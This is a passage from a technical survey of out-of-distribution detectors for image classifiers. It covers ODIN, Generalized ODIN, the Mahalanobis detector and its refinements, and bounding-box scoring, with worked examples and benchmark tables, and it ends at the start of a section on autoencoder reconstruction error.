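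Whether the new ranking is better depends on the logits of real outliers. In one example from CIFAR-10, a photograph of a dog had a fairly high cat logit, because cats and dogs look alike, and much lower logits for cars and trucks. An outlier had one high logit and the rest close together. The dog's logits resemble those of the first input in the table and the outlier's resemble those of the second, so a high temperature ranks the two correctly.

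Temperature scaling also corrects one of the two errors that the maximum-softmax rule made on the cat, dog and truck classifier. The picture of a cat and a dog had a top probability of 50%, barely above the random pattern's 46%. Its gap is 1.33, compared with 0.4 for the pattern and 2 for the ordinary cat. A cut-off of 1 therefore accepts both ID pictures and flags the pattern. The detector still accepts the aeroplane, because its gap of 5 is the largest.

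With many classes, the scores are so close together that rounding matters. For the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, increasing the gap by 1 raises the score by about 0.000001, which is roughly the spacing between 16-bit floating-point numbers near that score. Using 32-bit arithmetic or computing the gap directly from the logits avoids this problem.

### Why the input step was expected to help

For a small ε, the step raises log S by about ε times the sum of the absolute values of its gradient, so inputs with steeper gradients gain more. Suppose an ID image and an outlier both have a gap of 8, and the absolute values of the gap's gradient sum to 2,000 for the ID image and 500 for the outlier. With ε = 0.0014, the gaps rise to 10.8 and 8.7, and a threshold can now separate them. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this step is about a third of one brightness level in an 8-bit image, which is too small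 a change to see.

Liang and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 images tended to have steeper gradients than most outliers, even among images with the same softmax score. A plausible reason is that an ID image contains patterns the network has learned to recognise, and small changes can strengthen them. This tendency is empirical and can fail, since outliers that share those patterns may have equally steep gradients. A large ε also makes the approximation inaccurate and worsens detection. For one outlier set, made of crops from scene photographs, the best ε with CIFAR-10 was zero on all three networks tested, so the step did not help.

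*Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) builds a detector on a seemingly opposite observation, that confidence is more robust to perturbation on ID inputs than on outliers. The two findings may be compatible, because at T = 1 the gradient of log S shrinks towards zero as the top probability approaches 100%, so a small change to a very confident ID image hardly affects its score. Comparing images with equal scores or using a high temperature removes this effect.

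Good results for ODIN would not show that the gradient itself is useful. In *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?*, Igoe, Chung and colleagues (2022) argue that researchers have mistaken the success of gradient-based detectors for evidence that gradients are necessary. They report that their own detector, which uses no gradients, is more accurate and needs less computation than earlier baselines.

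### The original experiments

Liang and colleagues trained DenseNet and Wide ResNet, two leading image networks in 2017, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The outliers were photographs from TinyImageNet (a 200-class subset of ImageNet) and two scene collections, all cropped or shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, and two kinds of random noise. For each outlier set, they tried 10 temperatures and 21 values of ε on 1,000 held-out images, kept the pair with the lowest FPR95, and tested on the rest of the set. In other experiments, they used one CIFAR collection as outliers for the other, and trained on 80 of the CIFAR-100 classes with the remaining 20 as outliers. The FPR95 values for DenseNet were as follows.

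| ID data | Outliers | Maximum softmax | ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet, cropped | 34.7% | 4.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 57.1% | 47.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | Gaussian noise | 95.4% | 0.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet, cropped | 67.8% | 17.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet, shrunk | 82.2% | 44.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 81.8% | 81.4% |
| 80 classes of CIFAR-100 | the other 20 classes | 84.1% | 81.1% |

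These were large improvements at the time, but nearly all of them came from far-OOD images. ODIN almost eliminated errors on noise and did very well on crops, which show fragments of scenes rather than centred objects like those in CIFAR. It did less well on whole photographs shrunk to the same size. On unseen classes from the same collection, it gained three points, and more than four in five outliers still passed as in-distribution. For instance, a picture of a red pepper produced almost the same pattern of logits as a picture of an apple, and neither temperature scaling nor a small input perturbation can separate images that the network treats alike.

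The gain also depended on the network. With CIFAR-10 and cropped TinyImageNet, the Wide ResNet had a similar baseline of 38.9%, but ODIN reduced it only to 23.4%. The Wide ResNet was the more accurate of the two classifiers, so accuracy doesn't reliably predict how well ODIN will work.

Like the baseline, ODIN tends to confuse ID images that the classifier gets wrong with OOD images. When Liang and colleagues set the threshold to accept 80% of ID images, DenseNet labelled up to 98.5% of the accepted images correctly but only about 82% of the rejected ones. Many of the false alarms are therefore images that are hard to classify.

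### Three passes per input

According to Shafaei and colleagues, ODIN needs two forward passes and one backward pass. Ordinary classification already requires the first forward pass. A backward pass that computes gradients only for the input takes about as much arithmetic as a forward pass, so ODIN roughly triples the computation per image. For ResNet-50, that adds about 8 billion multiply-adds, three times as many as an exhaustive search through the stored features of all the ImageNet training images.

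| Cost item | ODIN on the ResNet-50 example |
|---|---|
| Setup computing | about 50 minutes to try all 210 pairs of T and ε on 1,000 outliers and 1,000 ID images, at 7 milliseconds per pass |
| Run computing | one extra forward pass and one backward pass |
| Storage | three numbers: T, ε and the threshold |
| Extra data | 1,000 tuning outliers in the original procedure, plus held-out ID images |
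| Settings to tune | T, ε and the threshold |

The backward pass also increases memory use, because it needs the activations of the inner layers, which a classifier can normally discard as it processes an image. It also rules out ODIN when an engineer can access the model only through an interface that returns outputs. Setting ε to zero removes both problems, and ODIN then needs no more computation or memory than the baseline. Since the 2021 survey concludes that temperature generally contributes more than the input step, this version is worth testing first.

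### Tuning on outliers

The temperature is fairly easy to choose, because any large value gives nearly the same ranking. The step size ε is harder to choose, because the step should raise the scores of ID images more than those of outliers, and measuring that difference requires outliers as well as ID images.

The best ε varied with the classifier and the outliers. For DenseNet on CIFAR-10, it was 0.0014 for every outlier set except the cropped scenes, where it was zero. On CIFAR-100, it ranged from 0.0018 to 0.0038. The usual temperature also had exceptions. For DenseNet, the best value was 1 when the outliers were the 20 held-out classes, and when they were noise and the network had been trained on all of CIFAR-100.

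Liang and colleagues nevertheless considered the choice of tuning outliers unimportant, because settings tuned on one set usually worked on the others. One exception in their results was DenseNet tuned on the cropped scenes, which had an FPR95 of 14.9% on shrunk TinyImageNet images, compared with 7.5% when tuned on that set. This was still far below the baseline's 40.7%, but the outlier sets were all small photographs or noise, so this was a mild test. Shafaei and colleagues tuned and tested on different collections throughout. They ranked ODIN first, but its average accuracy was below 80%.

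A comparison in *Generalized ODIN* by Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2020) suggests that tuning ODIN without outliers can hurt detection much more. With CIFAR-10 as ID data and photographs of house numbers as outliers, FPR95 was 13.8% when ODIN was tuned on house numbers and 51.3% when it was tuned without any outliers. The first figure comes from an earlier paper that used the same network design, so the two versions ran on separately trained networks. This could explain part of the gap, because for one outlier set the share of outliers caught by ODIN tuned without outliers had a standard deviation of 16 percentage points across three training runs. With CIFAR-100 as ID data and shrunk TinyImageNet images as outliers, ODIN did better when tuned without outliers, with an FPR95 of 40.6% against 57.4%.

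### Generalized ODIN

To avoid tuning on outliers, Hsu and colleagues changed both parts of ODIN. For the input step, they tried six values of ε and chose the one that gave the highest total score on held-out ID images after perturbation. These images need no labels. The method assumes that a step that raises ID scores a lot will raise outlier scores less, but it doesn't check this.

For the temperature, they replace the fixed T with a number that the network computes for each input. The logit of class i becomes

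f_i(x) = h_i(x) / g(x)

where h_i(x) measures how well the input matches class i, and g(x) is a number between 0 and 1 that the network computes from its last features. The reasoning comes from conditional probability. A softmax classifier reports the probability of a class *given that the input is ID*, which equals the probability that the input is ID and belongs to the class, divided by the probability that it is ID. For an outlier these might be 0.09 and 0.1. Both are low, but their ratio is 0.9, and the classifier looks confident. If h and g behave like the numerator and denominator, the detector can avoid the problem by using the largest h_i as its score.

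The training data has no labels that mark inputs as outliers, so this separation is only a tendency. When an ID training image matches its class weakly, the network can still reduce its training error by making g smaller, which leaves h low. Hsu and colleagues tried an inner product, a Euclidean distance and a cosine as ways for h to measure the match, and found the cosine the most robust. With CIFAR-100 and DenseNet, the cosine version had an FPR95 of 6.7% on shrunk TinyImageNet images and 23.0% on house numbers, compared with 40.6% and 64.7% for ODIN without outliers for tuning.

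Generalized ODIN requires retraining the network, so it is no longer post-hoc. For ResNet-50, g would add only about 2,000 weights, but the network has to learn them together with all its other weights. Classification accuracy can also fall. With the cosine version, a ResNet-34 labelled 75.8% of CIFAR-100 test images correctly, down from 78.5%, though accuracy on CIFAR-10 hardly changed. Stronger regularisation reduced the drop to about one percentage point but made the cosine version a worse detector. Generalized ODIN still perturbs the input, so it needs as much computation at run time as ODIN.

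Hsu and colleagues also tested which kinds of novelty these detectors catch. They trained a ResNet-34 on photographs of 173 classes from DomainNet, which shows the same objects as photographs, sketches and quick drawings. The AUROC values follow, with ODIN at T = 1000 and ε chosen on ID data.

| Outliers | What is new | Maximum softmax | ODIN | Generalized ODIN (cosine) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs of other classes | content | 75.1% | 69.9% | 69.8% |
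| Sketches of the same classes | style | 75.5% | 80.7% | 84.5% |
| Sketches of other classes | both | 81.8% | 85.7% | 89.1% |
| Quick drawings of the same classes | style | 78.8% | 96.4% | 96.9% |

Both versions of ODIN beat the baseline when the style changed but did worse when only the classes changed. They are therefore a poor choice for detecting new diseases in correctly taken X-rays and a better choice for detecting images from an unfamiliar source. But if the classifier can still label those images correctly, many of the extra detections will be unwanted.

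### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent tests are less favourable to ODIN than the original ones. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Liang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) compared post-hoc detectors on a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10. Averaged over six outlier sets, ODIN's FPR95 was 63.81%, compared with 37.17% for maximum softmax, and its AUROC was 86.26%, compared with 89.83%. ODIN had the highest AUROC of the post-hoc detectors on handwritten digits, which look very different from the training photographs. With CIFAR-100 as the outliers, its FPR95 was 77.04%, compared with 53.10% for maximum softmax, whereas in 2017 ODIN had the lower FPR95 on the same pair of datasets. The network and the tuning procedure both differ from those in the original test, and either could explain the reversal. Gutbrod and colleagues also report low scores for ODIN on medical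 images.

The same paper proposes a detector called LogitGap, whose basic score is the top logit minus the mean of the others. This score ranks inputs exactly as ODIN does with an unlimited temperature and no input perturbation. The tested version uses only the highest logits, usually the top 20%, because the lowest ones overlap heavily between ID inputs and outliers. Its average FPR95 on CIFAR-10 was 34.91%. If the 20% rule applied there, the score used only two of the ten logits, and the low logits that a high temperature brings into ODIN's score were mostly noise on that network. On ImageNet with CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, Liang, Hou and colleagues measured an average FPR95 of 75.18% for LogitGap and 78.83% for maximum softmax, so LogitGap still missed most outliers.

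Published results for ODIN are hard to compare because researchers set ε in different ways. Liang and colleagues tuned it on each outlier set, while *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) uses ε = 0.002 for both CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, although the images differ greatly in size and content. Fixed settings give a fairer estimate of what an engineer without outlier data could expect, but they may understate how well ODIN can perform with good tuning data.

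The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) lists ODIN as one of several refinements of maximum softmax, alongside newer scores based on the logit gap. Researchers also combine ODIN's input perturbation with other scores. The original Mahalanobis detector includes it, and *VMF-GOS* (2026), a detector for training sets in which some classes are rare, perturbs each input as ODIN does, then computes an energy score from the result. The perturbation still requires the extra forward and backward passes for each input.

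## Mahalanobis distance to the classes in feature space

ODIN uses only the logits, so it misses any information that the final layer discards. The Mahalanobis detector uses the features, as the nearest-neighbour rule does, but rather than storing individual examples, it reduces the training data to one average feature vector per class and one matrix that describes how features vary around those averages. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) proposed it as a post-hoc detector for any softmax classifier.

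### Deriving the score

Let z be the feature vector of an input. Setup starts with the mean of each class c, averaged over its N_c training images:

μ_c = (1/N_c) · Σ z_i

The next step subtracts from each training image's features the mean of its own class, written μ(i) for image i, and computes the covariance matrix of the remainders over all N images:

V = (1/N) · Σ (z_i − μ(i)) (z_i − μ(i))ᵀ

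The diagonal of V holds the variance of each feature, and the other entries record which features rise and fall together. All classes share one matrix. A separate matrix for each class would be hard to estimate, because with 2,048 features it has about 2.1 million distinct entries and an ImageNet class has only about 1,300 images. The detector score is the distance to the nearest class mean, measured relative to this spread:

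S(x) = min_c (z − μ_c)ᵀ V⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

Suppose two uncorrelated features have variances of 4 and 0.25, and class A has its mean at (0, 0). The squared Mahalanobis distance from that mean is the first feature squared divided by 4, plus the second squared divided by 0.25. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are equally far from the mean in ordinary distance, but they score 1 and 16 because they are one and four standard deviations away. A deviation therefore counts for more in a direction in which the training data vary less.

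Adding a class B with mean (8, 0) shows what this score captures and the softmax does not. The probabilities below assume that both classes are Gaussian and equally common.

| Input | Distance to A | Distance to B | Probability of A | Detector score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 16 | 99.97% | 0 |
| (2, 0) | 1 | 9 | 98.2% | 1 |
| (0, 2) | 16 | 32 | 99.97% | 16 |

The classifier is as confident about the outlier at (0, 2) as about the exact centre of class A, and more confident than about the ordinary input at (2, 0). This follows from the density of a Gaussian class, whose logarithm is a constant minus half the Mahalanobis distance. If all classes share V, the term zᵀV⁻¹z is the same for each of them and cancels when Bayes' rule turns densities into class probabilities. The remaining terms are a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, which is the form of a logit. The Mahalanobis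 score keeps the cancelled term, which grows as an input moves away from every class.

Lee and colleagues use this link to argue that the features of a trained softmax classifier might be Gaussian. Gaussian classes with a shared covariance produce softmax probabilities, but so do many other distributions, so the link is not enough to show that the features are Gaussian. As further evidence, they labelled test images by the nearest class mean and matched the softmax classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and house numbers. That supports the positions of the means, but not necessarily the assumed shape of the classes around them. *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) reports that a version of the score that ignores class labels detected outliers almost as well as the original, so the distance to a particular class may matter less than the derivation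 suggests.

### The original detector and the one-layer form

The score above, computed on the last features before the logits, is the one-layer form. It has nothing to tune except the threshold. The detector that Lee and colleagues actually recommended is more elaborate and works on several layers:

1. Average each channel of an inner layer over the image to get a short feature vector, and find the nearest class mean for that layer.
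2. Move every pixel value by a small amount ε in the direction that reduces the distance, much as ODIN does, then run the altered image through the network and compute the layer's score.
3. Repeat this for the other layers and add up the scores, each multiplied by its own weight.

A logistic regression learns the weights from 1,000 ID images and 1,000 tuning outliers. In the main experiments, the tuning outliers came from the same collection as the test outliers. Lee and colleagues chose ε from 11 values on the same 2,000 images. The input step needs a backward pass and another forward pass for every layer used, so the full detector can take more computation than ODIN.

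They tested each addition separately on a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10, with house numbers as outliers. They report the share of outliers caught, and the table shows this converted to FPR95.

| Detector | FPR95 |
|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 67.5% |
| ODIN | 13.5% |
| Mahalanobis, last layer only | 45.5% |
| Mahalanobis, last layer with input step | 7.7% |
| Mahalanobis, several layers | 8.6% |
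| Mahalanobis, several layers with input step | 3.6% |

The one-layer form beat the baseline but missed more than three times as many outliers as ODIN. The detector's early reputation therefore comes largely from the parts that need outliers for tuning.

Lee and colleagues also tried tuning with adversarial examples made from ID images instead of outliers. Their results were mixed, although they conclude that the detector maintains its performance. In 5 of the 18 combinations of network, ID data and outliers, the share of outliers caught fell by more than 20 percentage points. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, FPR95 on house numbers rose from 8.1% to 58.1%. ODIN tuned the same way did worse, at 87.8%.

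The multi-layer form has done poorly in later comparisons on everyday photographs. Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, list its FPR95 for CIFAR-10 as 61.47% on far-OOD images and 92.96% on near-OOD images, compared with 32.22% and 49.90% for the one-layer form. For CIFAR-100, its near-OOD AUROC was 46.31%, which is worse than chance. (A later section covers its results on medical images.)

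Much of the failure probably arises because early layers respond mainly to edges, colours and textures, which near-OOD images share with the training data. Yahiaoui and colleagues saw a similar effect in their own detector. Adding the last three convolutional layers of each block to the final features raised its AUROC for CIFAR-100 from 83.48% to 90.01% on far-OOD images but lowered it from 79.62% to 77.05% on near-OOD ones. Müller and Hein (2025) report in *Mahalanobis++* that researchers have since moved to using the final features alone, so the rest of this section covers the one-layer form.

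### Storage and computing for the one-layer form

In the ResNet-50 example, the 1,000 class means take up 8.2 MB at four bytes per number, and the inverse of V takes up 16.8 MB. The total of 25 MB is about a quarter of the storage for a 1% nearest-neighbour reference set, and it doesn't grow with the number of training images.

Computing the formula separately for every class would take about 4.2 billion multiply-adds per input, as much as ResNet-50 itself. Expanding the product avoids this:

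(z − μ_c)ᵀ V⁻¹ (z − μ_c) = zᵀV⁻¹z − 2 zᵀ(V⁻¹μ_c) + μ_cᵀV⁻¹μ_c

The first term is the same for every class and takes 4.2 million multiply-adds. The vectors V⁻¹μ_c and the last term don't depend on the input, so an engineer can compute them during setup. The middle term then takes 2,048 multiply-adds per class, or about 2 million for all classes. The total is roughly 6 million, less than 0.2% of the classifier's computation.

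| Cost item | One-layer Mahalanobis on the ResNet-50 example |
|---|---|
| Setup computing | one pass of the training images through the classifier (about two and a half hours), then one matrix inversion |
| Run computing | about 6 million multiply-adds |
| Storage | 25 MB |
| Extra data | no outliers; the training images with their labels, and held-out ID images |
| Settings to tune | the threshold |

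Lee and colleagues also add new classes without retraining the network, by computing each new class's mean and blending its covariance into the shared matrix. Storing class means raises fewer privacy problems than storing neighbours, because each mean is an average over a class, although the mean of a class with only one or two patients would still reveal a good deal about them.

A small training set can also leave the matrix V without an inverse. V has an inverse only if the training features vary in every direction, which requires at least as many images as features and classes combined. A hospital's 1,500 images are therefore too few for a network with 2,048 features. *Igeood* (2022) notes that V often lacks an inverse in practice and that the detector then uses a pseudo-inverse, which ignores the directions without variation. The formula still works, but the detector misses outliers that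 differ from the training data only in those directions.

### Relative Mahalanobis distance

The plain score detects far-OOD inputs much better than near-OOD ones. In *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) traced the problem to features that carry no information about novelty. They split the distance into contributions from the directions in which the features vary (the eigenvectors of V). With CIFAR-100 as ID data and CIFAR-10 as outliers, the outliers were farther away than ID images only in the 120 directions with the most variation. The two groups had similar distances in the remaining directions, which still contributed a large part of the total.

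For example, suppose 1,000 directions carry no information and the features are Gaussian. Each of these directions adds 1 to the distance on average, so their sum is about 1,000, with a standard deviation of 45. If an outlier adds 30 through the informative directions, that increase is well within the normal fluctuation of the sum.

The remedy is to fit one more Gaussian to all the training data, ignoring the labels, and subtract the distance to its mean. If μ_0 and V_0 are the mean and covariance of the whole training set, the relative score is

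S(x) = min_c [ (z − μ_c)ᵀ V⁻¹ (z − μ_c) ] − (z − μ_0)ᵀ V_0⁻¹ (z − μ_0)

Along directions in which the classes do not differ, the variation within a class is nearly the same as the overall variation, so the two distances cancel. The overall variation is much larger along directions that separate the classes, so the subtraction removes little there. On artificial data with only one informative direction, Ren and colleagues found that the subtraction raised AUROC from 83.13% to 100%. It adds no settings but requires a second matrix, which brings storage to about 42 MB and run-time computation to about 10 million multiply-adds in the ResNet-50 example.

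The gains depended heavily on how the network had learned its features. These are near-OOD AUROC values.

| Network and test | Plain | Relative | Maximum softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch: CIFAR-100, outliers CIFAR-10 | 74.91% | 81.01% | 80.14% |
| Trained from scratch: DNA sequences | 53.10% | 68.98% | 66.53% |
| Pre-trained only: user requests, outliers of unknown intent | 75.48% | 91.98% | not available |
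| Pre-trained, then fine-tuned: the same requests | 97.92% | 97.62% | 96.99% |
| Pre-trained, then fine-tuned: CIFAR-100, outliers CIFAR-10 | 94.42% | 93.09% | 92.30% |

Both fine-tuned networks in the table did slightly better with the plain score. Ren and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning already removes most of the uninformative variation that the subtraction is meant to correct. But a fine-tuned language model still gained 16 points from the relative score on DNA sequences.

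The DNA experiments also showed that the plain score can get worse as the classifier's accuracy improves. Between training steps 50,000 and 500,000, test accuracy rose from 82.20% to 85.71%, while the plain score's AUROC fell from 66.19% to 53.10%. The relative score improved along with accuracy and then levelled off. Engineers should therefore retest the detector after retraining a classifier, even if accuracy has improved.

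### Feature length and Mahalanobis++

Müller and Hein investigated why the plain Mahalanobis score works on some ImageNet networks and fails on others that are similarly accurate. One vision transformer with 84.5% accuracy had an FPR95 of 31.3% on NINCO, a near-OOD dataset whose makers removed images containing ImageNet objects. SwinV2-B, a different transformer design with 87.1% accuracy, had an FPR95 of 58.2%.

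The lengths of the feature vectors explain this. In a high-dimensional Gaussian, nearly all vectors have almost the same length. With 1,024 independent features, each with a mean of zero and a variance of 1, the average length is 32 and the standard deviation only 0.7. Müller and Hein sampled feature vectors from the Gaussians fitted to SwinV2-B's 1,024 features and compared their lengths with those of the real vectors. The real lengths varied far more, both within classes and between them. The spread around the mean also differed from class to class, which contradicts the assumption of a shared covariance matrix.

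A one-dimensional example shows how this causes errors. Suppose class A has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, while class B, whose features are ten times as long, has a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 5. If the classes are equally large, the shared variance is 12.6. An outlier at zero is four standard deviations from class A and should score 16, but with the shared variance it scores 0.3. An ordinary member of class B at 30 is two standard deviations from its mean and should score 4, but it scores 7.9. The detector therefore rates the ID input, which has long features, as more anomalous than the outlier, which has short ones.

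Müller and Hein found the same pattern in SwinV2-B, where inputs with short features got low scores whether or not they were outliers. They then multiplied the features of the NINCO outliers by a constant and left the ID features unchanged. The detector caught every outlier when the outliers' features were doubled in length, but accepted all of them when the features were halved or even set to zero.

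This also explains the detector's failures on very simple inputs. Black images, single-colour images and some kinds of noise activate the network only weakly, so their feature vectors are short. But length alone is an unreliable sign of novelty. *Understanding the Feature Norm for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Park et al., 2023) reported that outliers tend to have shorter feature vectors than ID images, while Müller and Hein found that the natural outliers in NINCO often have longer ones.

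Mahalanobis++ addresses this problem by dividing every feature vector by its length before computing the means, the covariance matrix and the score, as nearest-neighbour detectors also do. This adds no settings and almost no computation. After normalisation, the spread of SwinV2-B's classes was more uniform, and its FPR95 on NINCO fell from 58.2% to 31.3%. False alarms were also spread a little more evenly, with the flagged ID test images coming from 728 of the 1,000 classes, up from 634.

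To see whether this holds generally, Müller and Hein tested 44 public ImageNet networks on five outlier sets, two of them near-OOD. These are the FPR95 values averaged over all the networks.

| Detector | All five outlier sets | The two near-OOD sets |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 52.7% | 65.6% |
| Nearest neighbours | 48.9% | 69.5% |
| Mahalanobis | 42.5% | 62.5% |
| ViM | 41.9% | 62.7% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 41.8% | 58.8% |
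| Relative Mahalanobis, normalised | 38.9% | 53.3% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 34.9% | 52.9% |

Mahalanobis++ improved on the plain Mahalanobis score for 41 of the 44 networks and was the best detector tested for 30. Its advantage over nearest neighbours can't come from normalisation, because both use it. Normalisation also largely replaces the relative correction, since subtracting the overall distance from the normalised score made the average result worse. Mahalanobis++ still classified more than half of the near-OOD images as in-distribution.

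The choice of network matters more than the choice between these scores. With Mahalanobis++, the average FPR95 ranged from 17.7% for the best network to 52.5% for the worst, a gap of 34.8 points, compared with the 7.6 points gained by normalising.

Müller and Hein used 17 kinds of synthetic image for the noise tests and counted a test as failed if FPR95 was at least 10%. SwinV2 failed 10 of the 17 tests with the plain score and none with Mahalanobis++. Mahalanobis++ also reduced the failures from 5 to none for a ConvNeXtV2 network and from 14 to none for a transformer pre-trained with CLIP.

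Two of the three exceptions were vision transformers trained with augreg, a carefully tuned mix of data augmentation and regularisation. Their average FPR95 rose from 25.7% to 28.3% and from 21.0% to 23.9%. The feature lengths of these networks already varied little, so there was nothing to correct, and the plain score on them was still better than most detectors on other networks.

The third exception was a ResNet-50, whose average FPR95 rose from 49.5% to 52.0%. Its FPR95 fell from 75.5% to 65.4% on near-OOD images but rose from 32.2% to 43.0% on far-OOD ones. Far-OOD detection may have worsened because those images produced features of unusual length in this network, and normalising removed that difference.

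This result may not apply to the ResNet-50 in the running example, which is less accurate (about 76%, compared with 80.9%) and so must have been trained differently. Yahiaoui and colleagues list results for the plain score on a standard public ResNet-50 that average 67% AUROC over the same five outlier sets. *MahaVar* reports 87.05% for Mahalanobis++, also on a public ResNet-50. The two papers may not have used the same weights, but the gap is large enough to suggest that normalising helps on the more common version. Testing both scores takes little compute because they use the same features, although choosing between them by FPR95 requires some outliers.

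### Refinements and a rival

Besides normalisation, another way to repair the shared covariance matrix is to adjust it after setup, as *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) does. On near-OOD tests with a ResNet-18, this reduced the plain score's average FPR95 from 73.30% to 62.48% and raised its AUROC from 68.78% to 79.83%. It also improved results for the relative score.

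*MahaVar* builds on Mahalanobis++ and uses the distances to all classes. An ID input is usually close to one class mean and far from the others, while an outlier tends to be moderately far from all. The variance of the distances across classes is therefore higher for ID inputs. The detector multiplies this variance by a weight α and subtracts the product from the distance to the nearest class.

Suppose one input has distances of 4, 12, 12, 12 and 12 to five classes, and another has distances of 4, 6, 6, 6 and 6. Mahalanobis++ gives both a score of 4. The variances of the distances are 10.24 and 0.64. Subtracting α times the variance, with α = 0.1, changes the scores to 2.98 and 3.94, so the second input now looks more anomalous.

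*MahaVar* reports the following average FPR95 values, using three networks for ImageNet and a ResNet-18 for the smaller images.

| ID data | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ | MahaVar | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 62.86% | 47.42% | 44.74% | 63.07% |
| CIFAR-100 | 90.68% | 70.33% | 68.03% | 78.69% |
| CIFAR-10 | 66.50% | 49.64% | 45.56% | 45.73% |

The extra gain is much smaller than the gain from normalising. The variance cannot replace the distance, because on its own it had an FPR95 of 88.90% on ImageNet. The benefit was smallest for a vision transformer with 768 features, where AUROC rose by 0.30 points, compared with about 1.2 for the other two networks. The method's theory assumes that all class means are equally far apart, which requires at least 999 features for 1,000 classes.

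The method has a setting, α, that must be tuned on outliers. The best α was 0.05 for ResNet-50 and 0.1 for a Swin transformer. With α = 0.2, the AUROC of ResNet-50 on the tuning outliers dropped from 92.75% to 89.30%. Those outliers came from OpenImage-O, which also supplied one of the five test sets, so the results may slightly overstate the method's performance. An alternative version replaces the weighted variance with a ratio and needs no tuning. Its FPR95 on ResNet-50 was 39.96%, compared with 41.27% for the tuned version, so it is the more attractive choice for anyone without outliers.

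*MahaVar* also tested Mahalanobis++ with ordinary Euclidean distance in place of Mahalanobis distance. Averaged over the three ImageNet networks, AUROC fell only from 87.75% to 87.39%. If that result holds elsewhere, the covariance matrix contributes little once the features have unit length, and an engineer short of memory could leave it out and store only the 8.2 MB of class means.

Yahiaoui and colleagues drop the Gaussian assumption. Their detector, bounding-box scoring, divides the training images of each class into clusters and records the lowest and highest value of every feature in each cluster. These ranges form a box. If a cluster's first feature runs from 0.2 to 0.6 and its second from 0.1 to 0.3, an input with features (0.5, 0.7) falls outside the second range. For each box of the predicted class, the detector counts the features that fall outside their ranges, and it uses the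 smallest count as the score. Another version adds up how far the values fall outside the ranges. The features include those of the last layer, scaled to unit length, and summaries of each channel in one or more convolutional layers.

When the classifier's confidence is low, the boxes of the predicted class may be the wrong ones to check. Another version therefore computes a score for every class and averages the scores, weighted by the classifier's probabilities. This helped most on ImageNet, where many classes are easy to confuse. The FPR95 values for a ResNet-50 were as follows:

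| Detector | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, one layer | 85.45% | 62.92% |
| Mahalanobis, several layers | 93.52% | 82.77% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 65.04% | 40.91% |
| Nearest neighbours | 70.87% | 34.13% |
| Bounding boxes, predicted class only | 71.90% | 34.81% |
| Bounding boxes, weighted over classes | 66.17% | 22.39% |

The weighted version clearly beat the other detectors on far-OOD images and came close to the relative Mahalanobis score on near-OOD ones. Yahiaoui and colleagues used no outliers for tuning and found that most design choices made little difference. But their comparison leaves out Mahalanobis++. Averaged over the five outlier sets, the weighted boxes have an FPR95 of 39.9%, almost the same as the 39.96% that *MahaVar* reports for its untuned version on ResNet-50. On a vision transformer, the two methods also perform about equally, both averaging about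 88% AUROC.

Setup is quick, taking Yahiaoui and colleagues 60 seconds for CIFAR-100, with 46 spent running the network and 14 clustering. Scoring the whole test set added 0.8 seconds to the 4 seconds of classification. On large datasets, however, the boxes can need much more storage than the Mahalanobis detector. Yahiaoui and colleagues set the number of clusters per class to the square root of the number of its training images, which gives about 35 boxes for each ImageNet class. With two limits for each of ResNet-50's 2,048 final features, the boxes would take up more than 570 MB even without the convolutional summaries, over twenty times as much as the Mahalanobis detector's means and matrix.

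## Variational autoencoders: reconstruction error and likelihood

An auxiliary-model detector doesn't depend on the classifier's features, which may leave out whatever makes an input unusual. Its second network is usually an autoencoder, which has two parts. The encoder turns an image x into a much shorter list of numbers z, called the code, and the decoder turns the code back into an image x̂. Training makes the difference between x and x̂ small on the training images. The detector score is the reconstruction error:

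S(x) = ‖x − x̂‖²

The argument that the network should reconstruct outliers badly is plausible, but it fails even in two dimensions. The argument is that the short code, or bottleneck, prevents the network from simply copying its input, so the network must rely on regularities in the training images, which outliers lack.

### Why outliers can reconstruct well

Suppose the ID data are points scattered around (0, 0), with a variance of 1 horizontally and 0.01 vertically. An autoencoder with a one-number code does best by keeping the horizontal coordinate and setting the vertical one to zero. For three points, the table gives the squared error at this and other code lengths, and the Mahalanobis score.

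| Point | Error, no code | Error, one-number code | Error, two-number code | Mahalanobis score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.1), ID | 1.01 | 0.01 | 0 | 2 |
| (10, 0), OOD | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| (0, 2), OOD | 4 | 4 | 0 | 400 |

The one-number autoencoder flags (0, 2) but reproduces (10, 0) perfectly, although that point is ten standard deviations from the centre. Reconstruction error measures the distance to the nearest point the decoder can produce. This decoder can produce any point on the horizontal line, and the training data occupy only a small part of that line.

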